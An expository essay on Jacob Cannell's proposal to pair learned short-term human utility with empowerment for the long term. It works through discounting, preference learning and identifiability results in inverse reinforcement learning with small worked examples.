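# Learning people's short-term utility from behaviour, and whether empowerment can cover what it misses

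## The proposal: learn what people want now, protect their options for later

An AI system that acts on a person's behalf needs some measure of what is good for that person. Economists and computer scientists use utility, a number for how good an outcome is for someone, but these numbers are hard to find out. Suppose a person with 100 dollars can buy an excellent meal tonight or keep the money. The meal gives an evening's pleasure, while the money gives little tonight but could pay for a train ticket or a repair next month, and the person may not yet know which. Most of the meal's value belongs to the short-term component of utility, which comes from what happens before some chosen cutoff, and most of the money's value belongs to the long-term component, which comes from everything after it.

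In his 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, and his replies to comments, Jacob Cannell proposed that an AI system handle the short-term and long-term components of people's utility differently. It would learn the short-term component from people. For the long-term component, it would increase people's options instead of trying to guess their goals. Cannell thought the short-term component was much easier to model.

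### Utility over time

The usual way to write down such trade-offs goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who introduced it in a five-page article in 1937. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, give it in this form, for a person at time $t$ who faces a stream of consumption $c_t, \dots, c_T$:

$$U_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} D(k)\,u(c_{t+k}), \qquad D(k) = \left(\frac{1}{1+\rho}\right)^{k}$$

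Here $u(c_{t+k})$ is the person's well-being $k$ periods ahead. The discount function $D(k)$ is the weight the person gives to utility $k$ periods ahead, and $\rho$ is the discount rate. At 5 per cent a year, utility ten years away counts about 61 per cent as much as utility today, and utility thirty years away about 23 per cent.

A cutoff $h$ splits the sum in two:

$$U_t = \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} D(k)\,u(c_{t+k}) \;+\; \sum_{k=h}^{T-t} D(k)\,u(c_{t+k})$$

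The left-hand sum is the short-term component and the right-hand sum the long-term one. Their relative size depends on how patient the person is. Suppose every year is equally good and the years go on forever. The first year then accounts for about 5 per cent of the total weight at a discount rate of 5 per cent, and a third at a rate of 50 per cent. A method that handles only the long-term component therefore covers nearly everything for a patient person but leaves out a great deal for an impatient one. Researchers have not settled which description fits people better. Frederick and colleagues found "spectacular variation" in estimated discount rates, both between studies and within them.

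Computer scientists use the same sum in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. *PB²* (2025), a paper on learning from human preferences, lists the parts of the standard model: states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$. The reward function gives the immediate utility of each step, as $u$ does above, and $\gamma$ corresponds to $1/(1+\rho)$.

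Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this kind, and he disavowed any connection between the formula and welfare. By 2002, according to Frederick and colleagues, researchers had tested virtually every assumption behind it and found each one false in at least some situations. One of those assumptions matters for any cutoff. The formula treats well-being in one period as independent of consumption in another, so a person's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should not depend on where they ate yesterday, though it often does. Well-being can also depend on what a person expects. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons explained saving by the pleasure of looking forward, and on his view the person who keeps the 100 dollars gets some of its utility tonight. The split into two components is a useful simplification,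 but even a perfect learner of tonight's utility would have to know something about yesterday and about the person's plans.

### Two meanings of "what people want now"

Even for tonight alone, "what the person wants" could mean two things. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate decision utility, the utility a person's choices imply, from experienced utility, how good or bad an outcome feels to the person as it happens. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean experienced utility. Modern economists mostly use it to mean decision utility, partly on the argument that rational people who care about how they feel will choose accordingly, so their choices already contain that information.

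Decision utility and experienced utility can differ, as they do for an imaginary patient with severe amnesia. He has two toasters, and the left one shocks him every time he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The two toasters have equal decision utility for him, even though the left one gives him much lower experienced utility. An assistant that learned from his choices would wrongly infer that the left toaster is as good for him as the right one.

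People with normal memories make related mistakes. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, 32 participants held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenter let the temperature rise to 15°C, which still hurt. The longer trial had all the pain of the shorter one and more, but 69 percent chose it when asked which they would rather repeat. Among the 21 people whose pain had clearly eased towards the end, 17 chose it. When the researchers ran the experiment again with 37 new participants, 65 percent chose the longer trial.

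Most participants could correctly say how long the trials had lasted, but they judged each episode by roughly the average of its worst and last moments and gave its length almost no weight. Patients at a Toronto hospital who reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy showed the same pattern. That average correlated at 0.67 with a patient's later rating of the whole procedure, while the procedure's length correlated at only 0.03, although lengths varied widely around a mean of 23 minutes. A system that took the cold-water choices at face value would conclude that the extra half minute was a benefit and would supply it.

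These were short episodes in which people sat still and endured something, and Kahneman and colleagues warn that the exact pattern may not carry over to other situations. They also recommend experienced utility only where a separate value judgement has established that feelings are what matters. Where it does apply, their way of adding it up conflicts with Samuelson's. They give each moment of an episode equal weight whatever its date, because how good an experience was does not depend on when someone evaluates it. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems both in that neutrality about time and in the axiom that one stretch of experience can be valued separately from the rest. Replacing choices with feelings would therefore still give an AI system a contested target.

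Cannell's wording is ambiguous about what the short-term component should target. In his replies he describes it as "hedonic" reward, which is experienced utility. But he would have the system use "learned human values" for it, and the most developed methods for learning those start from what people choose.

### How a system learns from choices

Preference-based learning fits a model of what people want to their choices, comparisons or ratings. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes a common version, which it credits to Christiano and colleagues in 2017. A person looks at two short samples of a program's behaviour and says which is better. The system fits a reward function to a collection of such answers, trains the program to score well on that function, and then collects comparisons of the program's new behaviour, and so on round the loop.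 The link between utility and answer is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{\exp R(a)}{\exp R(a) + \exp R(b)}$$

$R$ is the learned reward function and $P(a \succ b)$ is the probability that the person picks $a$ over $b$. If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being picked. If $R$ puts the restaurant meal one unit above keeping the money, the formula predicts that the person picks the meal 73 per cent of the time; a gap of two units gives 88 per cent. To fit $R$, the system searches for the reward function that makes the answers people gave most probable.

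Developers of language models use the same method. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes how evaluators compare two outputs for the same input, a neural network learns to predict which one they prefer, and its scores then guide the further training of the language model. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) lists comparisons as one source of information about what people want, along with demonstrations, rankings, physical corrections and the moments when a person switches the machine off.

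The Bradley–Terry formula is a behavioural model, an assumed rule for how a person's utility produces their choices. Inferring utility from choices requires some such rule, because choices don't show utility directly. Under this rule, whatever made a person more likely to pick an option counts as utility. The learned function therefore estimates decision utility and would not reflect the amnesiac's shocks.

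### Cannell's argument for protecting options

Cannell begins with the difficulty of learning what people will want in the distant future. People's values are complicated and change over time, so errors in a model of them compound the further ahead it predicts. He adds that it could be disastrous if a powerful system locked in a mistaken version of human values.

People with very different long-range goals need many of the same things to reach them. Someone who hopes to found an orchestra and someone who hopes to raise four children will both get further with money, good health and friends. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence. They have mostly treated it as a warning, because a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to gather power for itself. Cannell uses the same idea to argue that if having options helps with nearly every long-range goal, a system can advance a person's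 goals without knowing what they are, by increasing that person's options.

He measures options using empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a general alternative to utility functions that designers have to adjust case by case. Empowerment is the greatest influence an agent's actions could have on future states, measured in bits. A person who can reliably bring about any one of four different outcomes has two bits of empowerment, and a person who gets the same outcome whatever they do has zero. Having 100 dollars, for example, makes more futures possible than having no money.

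In reply to a sceptical reader, Cannell stated the argument mathematically. Let $V(w_t)$ be the value the person puts on the state of the world at time $t$, which the AI system does not know, and let $P(w_t)$ be a measure of the person's power in that state. He claims that, for a wide class of value functions, as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the plan that is best for $\sum_t \gamma^t P(w_t)$ becomes the plan that is best for $\sum_t \gamma^t V(w_t)$. A system could then plan well for $V$ by using $P$ instead. His claim relies on existing theorems, whose scope is open to dispute, and on the assumption that people's discount factors are close enough to 1. That assumption is empirical, and estimates of people's discount rates differ widely.

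He concludes, "Safe AI does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values." He also expects the approach to need little extra engineering, because an advanced system that sought power for itself would need a model of the world with agents in it and some estimate of how much influence each would have. Developers who wanted a helpful system could use the same components to estimate people's power instead.

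### The concession about the short term

Readers of the post soon raised the problem of spending. Charlie Steiner pointed out that an AI system which only maximised his power would oppose his using it, because using power often means giving some of it up. Steven Byrnes similarly objected that such a system would have him accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell largely agreed. He wrote that if a person had 100 dollars and saw a good restaurant, a system that maximised only their empowerment would always favour keeping the money. Empowerment approximates only the long-term component of utility, beyond "some reasonable future time cutoff", and choosing that cutoff is a separate problem.

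He did not think the concession weakened his position much, because he thought people who seem to be using up options are mostly exchanging them for others. Dinner with friends turns money into friendship, which is also a source of options. An expensive meal eaten alone at home is closer to a pure short-term reward. He considered shortening the horizon of the empowerment term to match human impatience, but warned that taking this too far would break the link between options and goals. He thought learned values were more promising for the near term.

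The whole division then depends on his claim that modelling the short-term component is "not nearly as difficult as accurately modelling the long term". He added that he had not investigated this much in the post, and that this was why the title includes "almost". The claim is somewhat plausible, because a system that recommends a restaurant can find out the next morning whether the evening went well and has many more evenings to learn from, whereas nobody can check a forecast of what a person will value in forty years. But modelling the long term is extremely hard, so modelling the short term could be far easier and still too hard to do reliably. Even in the restaurant example, someone who turns the meal down may dislike the restaurant or may need the money for rent. The refusal looks the same in both cases, because people's choices reflect both the short-term and long-term components.

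Researchers have since studied the second half of the proposal, protecting people's options, on its own. According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), the approach is appealing because an assistant could help people reach many possible futures without first inferring which they want. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help programmers. The assistant writes the predictable parts of the code and leaves the design decisions to the person. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) bases its measures of human power on the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, and includes a setting that gives more weight to goals people can reach soon. With such a setting, a measure of options can also cover the near term, which Cannell wanted to handle by learning what people want.

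Whether Cannell's division works depends first on whether a system can learn the short-term component from what people do and say, when their choices reflect both present and future concerns and may not match how they later feel. It also depends on whether the empowerment term makes up for the remaining errors. A term that favours keeping the money might usefully correct a system that overrates the 100-dollar meal, but it would make the error worse in a system that already underrates the meal. It would not correct a system that wrongly ranks a Thai dinner above an Italian one at the same price, because both leave the person with the same options tomorrow.

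## Theory: what a consistent chooser's behaviour reveals about immediate utility

People sometimes choose badly, which makes it hard to learn what they want. But even perfect choices might not reveal enough about their short-term utility. To test this, suppose a system can watch someone indefinitely, and this person plans well and discounts exponentially, giving utility $k$ steps away the weight $\gamma^k$. As Skalse and Abate point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2025), this is the only kind of discounting under which the passage of time alone never makes someone reverse a preference. Real people do reverse their preferences, but anything that can't be learned from this ideal person's behaviour is unlikely to be easier to learn from theirs.

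Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that scores best on a given reward function. Economists have long worked on the same problem under the name "dynamic discrete choice". *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and finds that they arrived at similar equations independently.

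One of the most common behavioural models is Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better actions exponentially more often:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a')\big)},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[V(s')]$$

Here $s$ is the person's current state, $a$ is an action and $s'$ is the state it leads to. $V(s')$ is the value of everything after $s'$ if the person keeps planning well. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never make a mistake. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with $Q$ in place of the learned reward. $Q$ adds the immediate utility $r(s,a)$ to the value of everything later, and people's choices depend only on the total.

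Some results below use a variant in which the person also allows for the randomness of their own later choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that the two versions leave exactly the same things undetermined.

### Choices with no later consequences

Taking the logarithm of the odds between two actions $a$ and $b$ separates the two parts of $Q$:

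$$\log\frac{P(a\mid s)}{P(b\mid s)}=\beta\,\big[r(s,a)-r(s,b)\big]+\beta\gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}[V(s'_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V(s'_b)]\big)$$

If two actions have the same later consequences, or none, the last term is zero and the odds depend only on immediate utility. Suppose a person chooses between a Thai and an Italian dinner at the same price, and neither choice affects anything tomorrow. If they pick the Thai dinner 73 per cent of the time, it gives them $1/\beta$ more immediate utility than the Italian one. If they pick it over a sandwich at that price 88 per cent of the time, it gives them $2/\beta$ more than the sandwich. The system can then infer that the gap in immediate utility between the Thai dinner and the sandwich is twice the gap between the two dinners.

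The system does not know how large either gap is, because $\beta$ is unknown. Someone who picks the Thai dinner 73 per cent of the time might like it slightly more and choose carefully, or like it much more and choose carelessly. The system also cannot tell whether any of the meals is good in absolute terms. Neither limit matters for recommending dinner to one person, but the unknown scale is a problem when a system has to weigh dinner against something it measures in other units.

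Even inferring the ratio between the gaps depends on the person making mistakes at the right rate. A person who never made mistakes would pick the Thai dinner every time and reveal only the order of their preferences. Skalse and colleagues stress that the extra information comes from the exact form of Boltzmann noise, and that many other kinds of error would not provide it.

For the choice between the restaurant meal and the 100 dollars, the last term is not zero, so the odds depend on both the pleasure of the meal and the future value of the money.

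### How the same behaviour can hide different feelings

Suppose Ann is at home and would like a coffee. Walking to the street gives her $-2$ units of utility, and the coffee then gives her 5. Staying home gives her 0, and so does turning back from the street, which ends the outing. If $\gamma=1$, Ann should go, since $-2+5=3$ is greater than 0.

Ben lives next door and has different feelings about the same trip. He enjoys the walk, gets only a little from the coffee and hates turning back.

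| Step or plan | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the street | −2 | +2 |
| Buy coffee | +5 | +1 |
| Turn back | 0 | −4 |
| Walk, then buy coffee | 3 | 3 |
| Walk, then turn back | −2 | −2 |

For both Ann and Ben, buying coffee once on the street is worth 5 units more than turning back, and setting out from home is worth 3 units more than staying in. With $\beta=1$, each sets out about 95 per cent of the time and, once on the street, buys coffee about 99 per cent of the time. Because these probabilities are the same for both, a system could not tell from their behaviour, however long it watched, that the walk is unpleasant for Ann and pleasant for Ben.

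Ben's utilities come from Ann's by a general rule called potential shaping:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. In this example $\Phi(\text{street})=4$ and $\Phi=0$ everywhere else, so arriving on the street adds 4 units and leaving it subtracts 4. The change cancels out over the whole trip. It lowers $Q$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, for every action available in state $s$, so the comparison between those actions stays the same.

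Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied this rule to learn how designers could add extra rewards to a program's training without changing which behaviour was best. They traced some well-known bugs to extra rewards that did not have this form. They also showed conversely that any other change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make the program behave worse unless the designer knows more about the environment.

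Behaviour can therefore show that Ann's trip is worth making without showing when its utility arrives. The short-term component depends on that timing.

### How much remains undetermined

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions that fit a person's behaviour. They assumed that the system knows how the environment works, how the person discounts future rewards and exactly how often the person takes each action in each state. Even then, for any values assigned to the states, there is exactly one reward function that gives those values and produces the observed behaviour.

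Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, there are $nk$ unknown utilities. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, $n$ fewer than the unknowns. Ann's outing has four unknown utilities and two observed frequencies. Her reward function is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data and a correct behavioural model would not determine it uniquely. Cao and colleagues call separating immediate from future rewards the "fundamental challenge" of inverse reinforcement learning.

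The logarithm of the choice probabilities is a reward function that always fits perfectly, as Rawat and Rust note. For Ann, with $\beta=1$, it assigns roughly 0 to the walk and to the coffee, $-3$ to staying home and $-5$ to turning back. These rewards describe someone who finds staying home miserable and for whom every future is equally good, so looking ahead makes no difference. Cao and colleagues found that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a person. With these methods, the reward for the walk would include the value of the coffee it leads to, and Ann would appear to like walking 3 units more than staying in.

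Uncertain outcomes add another ambiguity. If Ann's café makes good coffee half the time, her choices reveal only that a cup is worth 5 on average. She might get 5 from every cup, or 10 from a good one and nothing from a bad one. Skalse and colleagues proved that potential shaping and this kind of redistribution of utility between outcomes are the only sources of ambiguity for a Boltzmann-rational person. Someone who plans perfectly and never makes mistakes reveals even less, because they would set out for the café whether the coffee gave them 5 units or 500.

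### When the ambiguity matters

For many purposes, this doesn't matter. A system that helps Ann with her usual morning will give the same advice whichever reward function it has learned from those that fit her behaviour, because they all favour the same plan. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data are good enough for this if the environment stays the same. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent, and a driver can benefit from a better route even if the system doesn't know which part of the journey was pleasant.

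The ambiguity can matter when the environment changes. Suppose roadworks turn the walk into a loop that leads straight back home, with no chance to buy coffee. Ann would lose 2 units by setting out and Ben would gain 2. With $\beta=1$, she would go about 12 per cent of the time and he would go about 88 per cent. A system that had learned Ben's utilities from Ann's behaviour would send her out for a walk she dislikes. Skalse and colleagues proved a stronger result for reward functions that depend on where an action leads. Wherever an action has different consequences in the new environment, its learned utility could be almost anything.

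A cutoff can cause the same trouble with no change in the environment. If a system adds up the learned utility of the first $h$ steps and stops there, potential shaping no longer cancels out:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k R'(s_k,a_k,s_{k+1})=\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k R(s_k,a_k,s_{k+1})+\gamma^h\,\Phi(s_h)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The term $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every plan, because they all start in the same place. The term $\gamma^h\Phi(s_h)$ depends on where the person is at the cutoff, and we can't infer its size from behaviour. If the cutoff falls while Ann is on the street, the short-term component of her walk is $-2$ under her own reward function and $+2$ under Ben's.

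If the system also used the same learned reward function for the later steps, a $-4$ when Ann left the street would cancel the extra 4 units. Cannell's proposal replaces those steps with a measure of options, which does not contain the $-4$, so the error stays in the total. Moving the cutoff later shrinks the error only slowly. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a cutoff one year away leaves about 95 per cent of it. Cannell's mathematical argument for protecting options needs $\gamma$ to be close to 1, which is when the error shrinks least.

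Putting the cutoff after the coffee would avoid the problem, because $\Phi$ is zero once the outing has ended. That works for self-contained episodes, such as a meal whose effects are over by morning. It is harder for a whole life, because at any given time a person has usually given something up for a benefit that hasn't arrived yet.

### What would reveal the timing

An observer can separate immediate from later utility by watching people with different discount factors. Suppose Ann has a twin with the same tastes who gives the next step only half as much weight. Let $w$ be the utility of the walk and $c$ that of the coffee, with staying home set at 0. Ann's choices at home give $w+c=3$, and her twin's give $w+\tfrac{1}{2}c=0.5$, so $c=5$ and $w=-2$. The twin sets out about 62 per cent of the time, whereas an impatient person with Ben's tastes would set out about 92 per cent of the time.

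Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if two people share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or in how their environments respond to their actions, their behaviour usually determines that reward function up to an added constant. The difference has to affect the value of future states.

The twins show how demanding this is, because they have identical tastes and the system knows both discount factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* that even more reward functions fit the data when the discount factors are unknown. Estimates of people's discount rates vary so widely that a system could rarely take them as given.

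Errors also have a larger effect when the people being compared differ only slightly. In the coffee example, the estimate of $c$ is the difference between the twins' log-odds divided by the difference between their discount factors. If the discount factors are 1 and 0.5, an error of 0.05 in the log-odds changes the estimated value of the coffee by 0.1. If they are 1 and 0.99, the same error changes it by 5, which is as much as the coffee is worth. Cao and colleagues warn that this sensitivity is a serious concern in practice because of statistical errors.

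Watching one person in several environments avoids the need for twins. The roadworks would be enough to tell Ann from Ben, because Ann would mostly stay in. Closing the café would not help if the walk still led to the street. Ann would expect $-2+0=-2$ from going out and Ben would expect $2-4=-2$, so both would behave the same way. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for a learner that can place a person in any environment. The number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. An assistant in someone's home can't choose environments so freely, and it would also have to assume that the person's tastes stay the same from one environment to the next. Roadworks that made the walk noisy would break that assumption.

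Economists more often assume that they already know the utility of one action in every state, which they call an anchor. If turning back from the street is worth 0 to Ann, the coffee must be worth 5, because she prefers it by 5 units. If staying home is also worth 0, the walk must be worth $3-5=-2$. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that this always works. With $\beta=1$ and an anchor action $a_s$ worth 0 in each state, the variant with random later choices gives

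$$V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[V(s')\mid s,a_s]-\log P(a_s\mid s)$$

Every term except $V$ is known, and the equation has only one solution. Once the system has $V$, it can work out $Q$ from the choice frequencies and subtract the later value to find the immediate utility.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Whether the anchor matters depends on what the reward function is for. Any anchor predicts the same behaviour in the same environment, so the choice is harmless for that purpose. But someone who set the value of turning back at $-4$ would get Ben's utilities from Ann's choices. When the aim is to learn short-term utility, the anchor is an assumption about how something feels, and the other utilities follow from it.

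The assumption is sometimes reasonable. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on people who read serial fiction one episode at a time. Readers can quit at any point, and Lee and colleagues assume that quitting gives zero utility and ends the process. This lets them separate the utility of the current episode from the value of being able to continue. The assumption is plausible for explaining purchases but less so for describing feelings, since a reader who gives up on a cliffhanger may be frustrated. Any error in the value of quitting carries over into the estimates for the episodes.

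Known deadlines can also help. No steps follow the last choice before a process ends, so it is close to the one-off choice between dinners. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour over a fixed period can reveal the reward function up to a constant if that function does not change and the system knows the value of each final state. The person's possible actions must also lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states. These conditions are easier to meet in a board game than in an ordinary week, after which the person still has a job, savings and friends whose value the system would need to know.

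Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn the split directly with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which one part of a model represents immediate reward and another represents the potential. Kang shows that this recovers the true reward only if four conditions all hold: utility depends only on the state, not on the action; the outcome of every action is certain; the possible moves connect the states in the right way; and training reaches its exact optimum. The first condition alone excludes most everyday choices, in which the downside comes from the action.

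Recent work has extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that potential shaping has the same effect when states and actions are not limited to a finite list. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation to select one reward function from the many that fit. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the choice by assuming that the reward function has a simple structure. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers several interacting decision-makers and, instead of recovering the exact reward function, looks for one that leads to approximately the same behaviour. That is a sensible aim for predicting or imitating people, but it would not distinguish Ann's utility from Ben's.

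The most promising route for an AI assistant may be to ask people to compare short pieces of experience, as preference-based learning already does. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons between complete courses of events can't rule out potential shaping, but comparisons between fragments of any length can. If the choices have Boltzmann noise of a known strength, enough of these comparisons determine the utility of every possible step. For example, asking Ann whether she would prefer just the walk or nothing at all would distinguish her from Ben.

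This result assumes that people judge a fragment only by the utility within it. Ann would have to rate the walk at $-2$ and ignore the coffee at the end of it. If she thinks of the walk as the way to get coffee, she may rate it at $+3$, and the comparison then has the same flaw as her behaviour, because it includes the coffee's utility. We can't tell from the theory which of these people do when they give feedback.

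## Theory: what an inconsistent chooser's behaviour reveals

Ann and her twin discount exponentially, so they never abandon a plan just because time has passed. Real people do, and many psychologists and economists describe them better with hyperbolic discounting. Under this discount function, utility $t$ steps away has the weight

$$d(t)=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

where a larger $k$ means more impatience. With $k=1$, utility one step away counts half as much as utility now, and utility two steps away counts a third as much. The weight falls steeply at first and then levels off. If a step is a day, waiting from today until tomorrow halves the weight, but waiting one more day after a year lowers it by only 0.3 per cent.

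Under hyperbolic discounting, a person's choice between two payments can change with how far off they are. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) gives the example of someone who takes 1 dollar over 1.10 dollars when the choice is immediate, but prefers the 1.10 dollars when both are a year away. With $k=1$ and a day between the two payments, 1.10 dollars tomorrow is worth 0.55 dollars today, so the person takes the 1 dollar. When both are a year away, they are discounted almost equally, so the person prefers the larger one.

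### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate work through a case in which this kind of reversal ruins a plan. Suppose Cara, who has $k=1$, is thinking of joining a gym. Buying the membership gives her $-1$ unit of utility, exercising gives her $-16$ at the next step, and enjoying the benefits gives her 30 at the step after that. Going home gives her 0 at any point. At the outset, the full plan is worth

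$$-1-\frac{16}{2}+\frac{30}{3}=1$$

so joining and exercising looks better than staying at home. Once she has bought the membership, exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away. Exercising is now worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so she goes home.

What Cara does depends on whether she foresees this. Skalse and Abate define three ways of planning. A resolute person sticks to the original plan, so a resolute Cara would join and exercise. A naïve person makes the best plan at each step without expecting to abandon it, so a naïve Cara would join and then go home. A sophisticated person predicts their own later choices, so a sophisticated Cara would never join. For someone who discounts exponentially, all three lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate leave open which of the three fits people best.

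An assistant helping Cara has to decide which of her conflicting judgements to follow. It could help her keep to her plan, perhaps by arranging for a friend to meet her at the gym, or it could call her a taxi home. There is a good case for the plan. With these numbers, Cara would favour exercising until she reaches the gym, and she would enjoy the benefits afterwards. If we give each moment equal weight, as Kahneman and colleagues do when they add up experienced utility, the full plan is worth 13 units, compared with 0 for staying at home.

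But the Cara who wants to go home is the one who would have to exercise, and she may have learned something since she joined, such as how crowded the gym is. Her behaviour reflects both judgements but doesn't show which should take priority. An assistant that learns "what she wants now" follows whichever judgement she holds at the time. If its cutoff comes right after the exercise, the short-term component of the workout is $-16$, and all the benefits of exercising fall into the long-term component.

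### The same behaviour with a different best plan

To find the plan that is best when every moment counts equally, the assistant would still need to know Cara's utilities. If she is naïve and makes Boltzmann errors with $\beta=1$, she joins about 73 per cent of the time and, having joined, exercises about 27 per cent of the time. Dan has the same discount function and behaves identically, but his utilities are very different.

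| Step or plan | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Buy membership | −1 | +13 |
| Exercise | −16 | −44 |
| Enjoy the benefits | +30 | +30 |
| Go home after joining | 0 | −28 |
| Never join | 0 | 0 |
| Full plan, as judged before joining | 1 | 1 |
| Exercising minus going home, as judged at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Full plan, with every moment weighted equally | 13 | −1 |

With equal weights, Cara should join and exercise, and Dan should never join. Even with unlimited observations of either person's behaviour, an assistant could not tell which advice to give.

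Dan's utilities are Cara's with 14 units added to joining and 28 subtracted from whatever he does next. Both of them give the next step half weight, so the two changes cancel when they decide whether to join. At the gym, the subtraction lowers both of Dan's options equally, so it doesn't affect his choice. This is potential shaping adapted to their discount function. The changes don't cancel for an adviser who weights the two steps equally, because $14-28=-14$.

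Skalse and Abate proved that the problem is general. Their theorem covers noisy versions of all three ways of planning and needs these conditions:

- Every possible course of events ends within a fixed number of steps.
- The person's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the end.
- The adviser judges plans by exponential discounting, with a factor $\gamma$ that differs from the weight the person gives to the next step.

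Then, for every reward function the person might have, another one produces identical behaviour but has a different optimal plan. This is true even if the system knows the person's discount function, their error rate and how the environment works. Nearly all environments that end meet the second condition. A companion theorem covers discount functions that agree about the next step but differ later, though it proves only that the problem arises in some environments. The time limit is there because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless future, so many plans would have no finite value.

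The theorem applies to consistent people too. If someone discounts exponentially at 0.9 per step, an adviser who uses 0.95 faces the same ambiguity. That adviser could remove it by switching to 0.9, but no switch would work in general for Cara. Only exponential discounting is consistent, and no exponential function matches her weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so any consistent plan for her uses a discount function other than hers.

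However, Skalse and Abate proved only that a second reward function exists, not that it is plausible. It would be odd for Dan to get 13 units from signing a form and lose 28 by walking out of a gym. If the assistant could assume that going home is worth 0, as economists do when they choose an anchor, it could rule Dan out. Smaller distortions would be harder to dismiss and would be enough to change the advice whenever two plans are close in value.

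Economists have found conditions under which choices reveal more. They often use a simpler form of present bias, in which everything after the present gets one extra discount on top of the exponential one. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Tsubota (2021) proved that the choices of sophisticated people in a process with a fixed end determine their immediate utility, ordinary discount factor and extra discount. The method relies on how choices change over time. Cara and Dan face each choice only once, so the method would not help distinguish them.

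Another approach uses things that affect a person's later prospects but not their immediate utility, such as news that next year's fees will fall. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found that this evidence usually identifies the discount factors of sophisticated people, but that the factors are hard to estimate precisely from it. They attribute the difficulty to how poorly such evidence captures preference reversals, the defining feature of present bias.

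### Separating goals from mistakes

All of these results assume that the system knows the general form of the person's behavioural model. A real assistant would be unsure of it, and would have to infer both the model and the person's utilities from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone does not determine this split. For any behaviour and any reward function, some behavioural model connects the two. Suppose Cara joins the gym and goes home. These are some of the possible explanations:

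- She wants to be fit and gives too much weight to the present.
- She never looks ahead, and she likes buying memberships and going home.
- She has no preferences at all and acts out of habit.
- All her utilities have the opposite sign from those in the table, and she plans for the lowest total she can get, with the same present bias.

More observations do not help when the behavioural model is unknown, because each explanation on the list can be extended to fit whatever Cara does in any environment. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to conclude that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the data would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Rawat and Rust report a proof that, when the behavioural model is known, what a system learns in sufficiently varied environments can carry over to new ones, even if the reward function is not fully identified.

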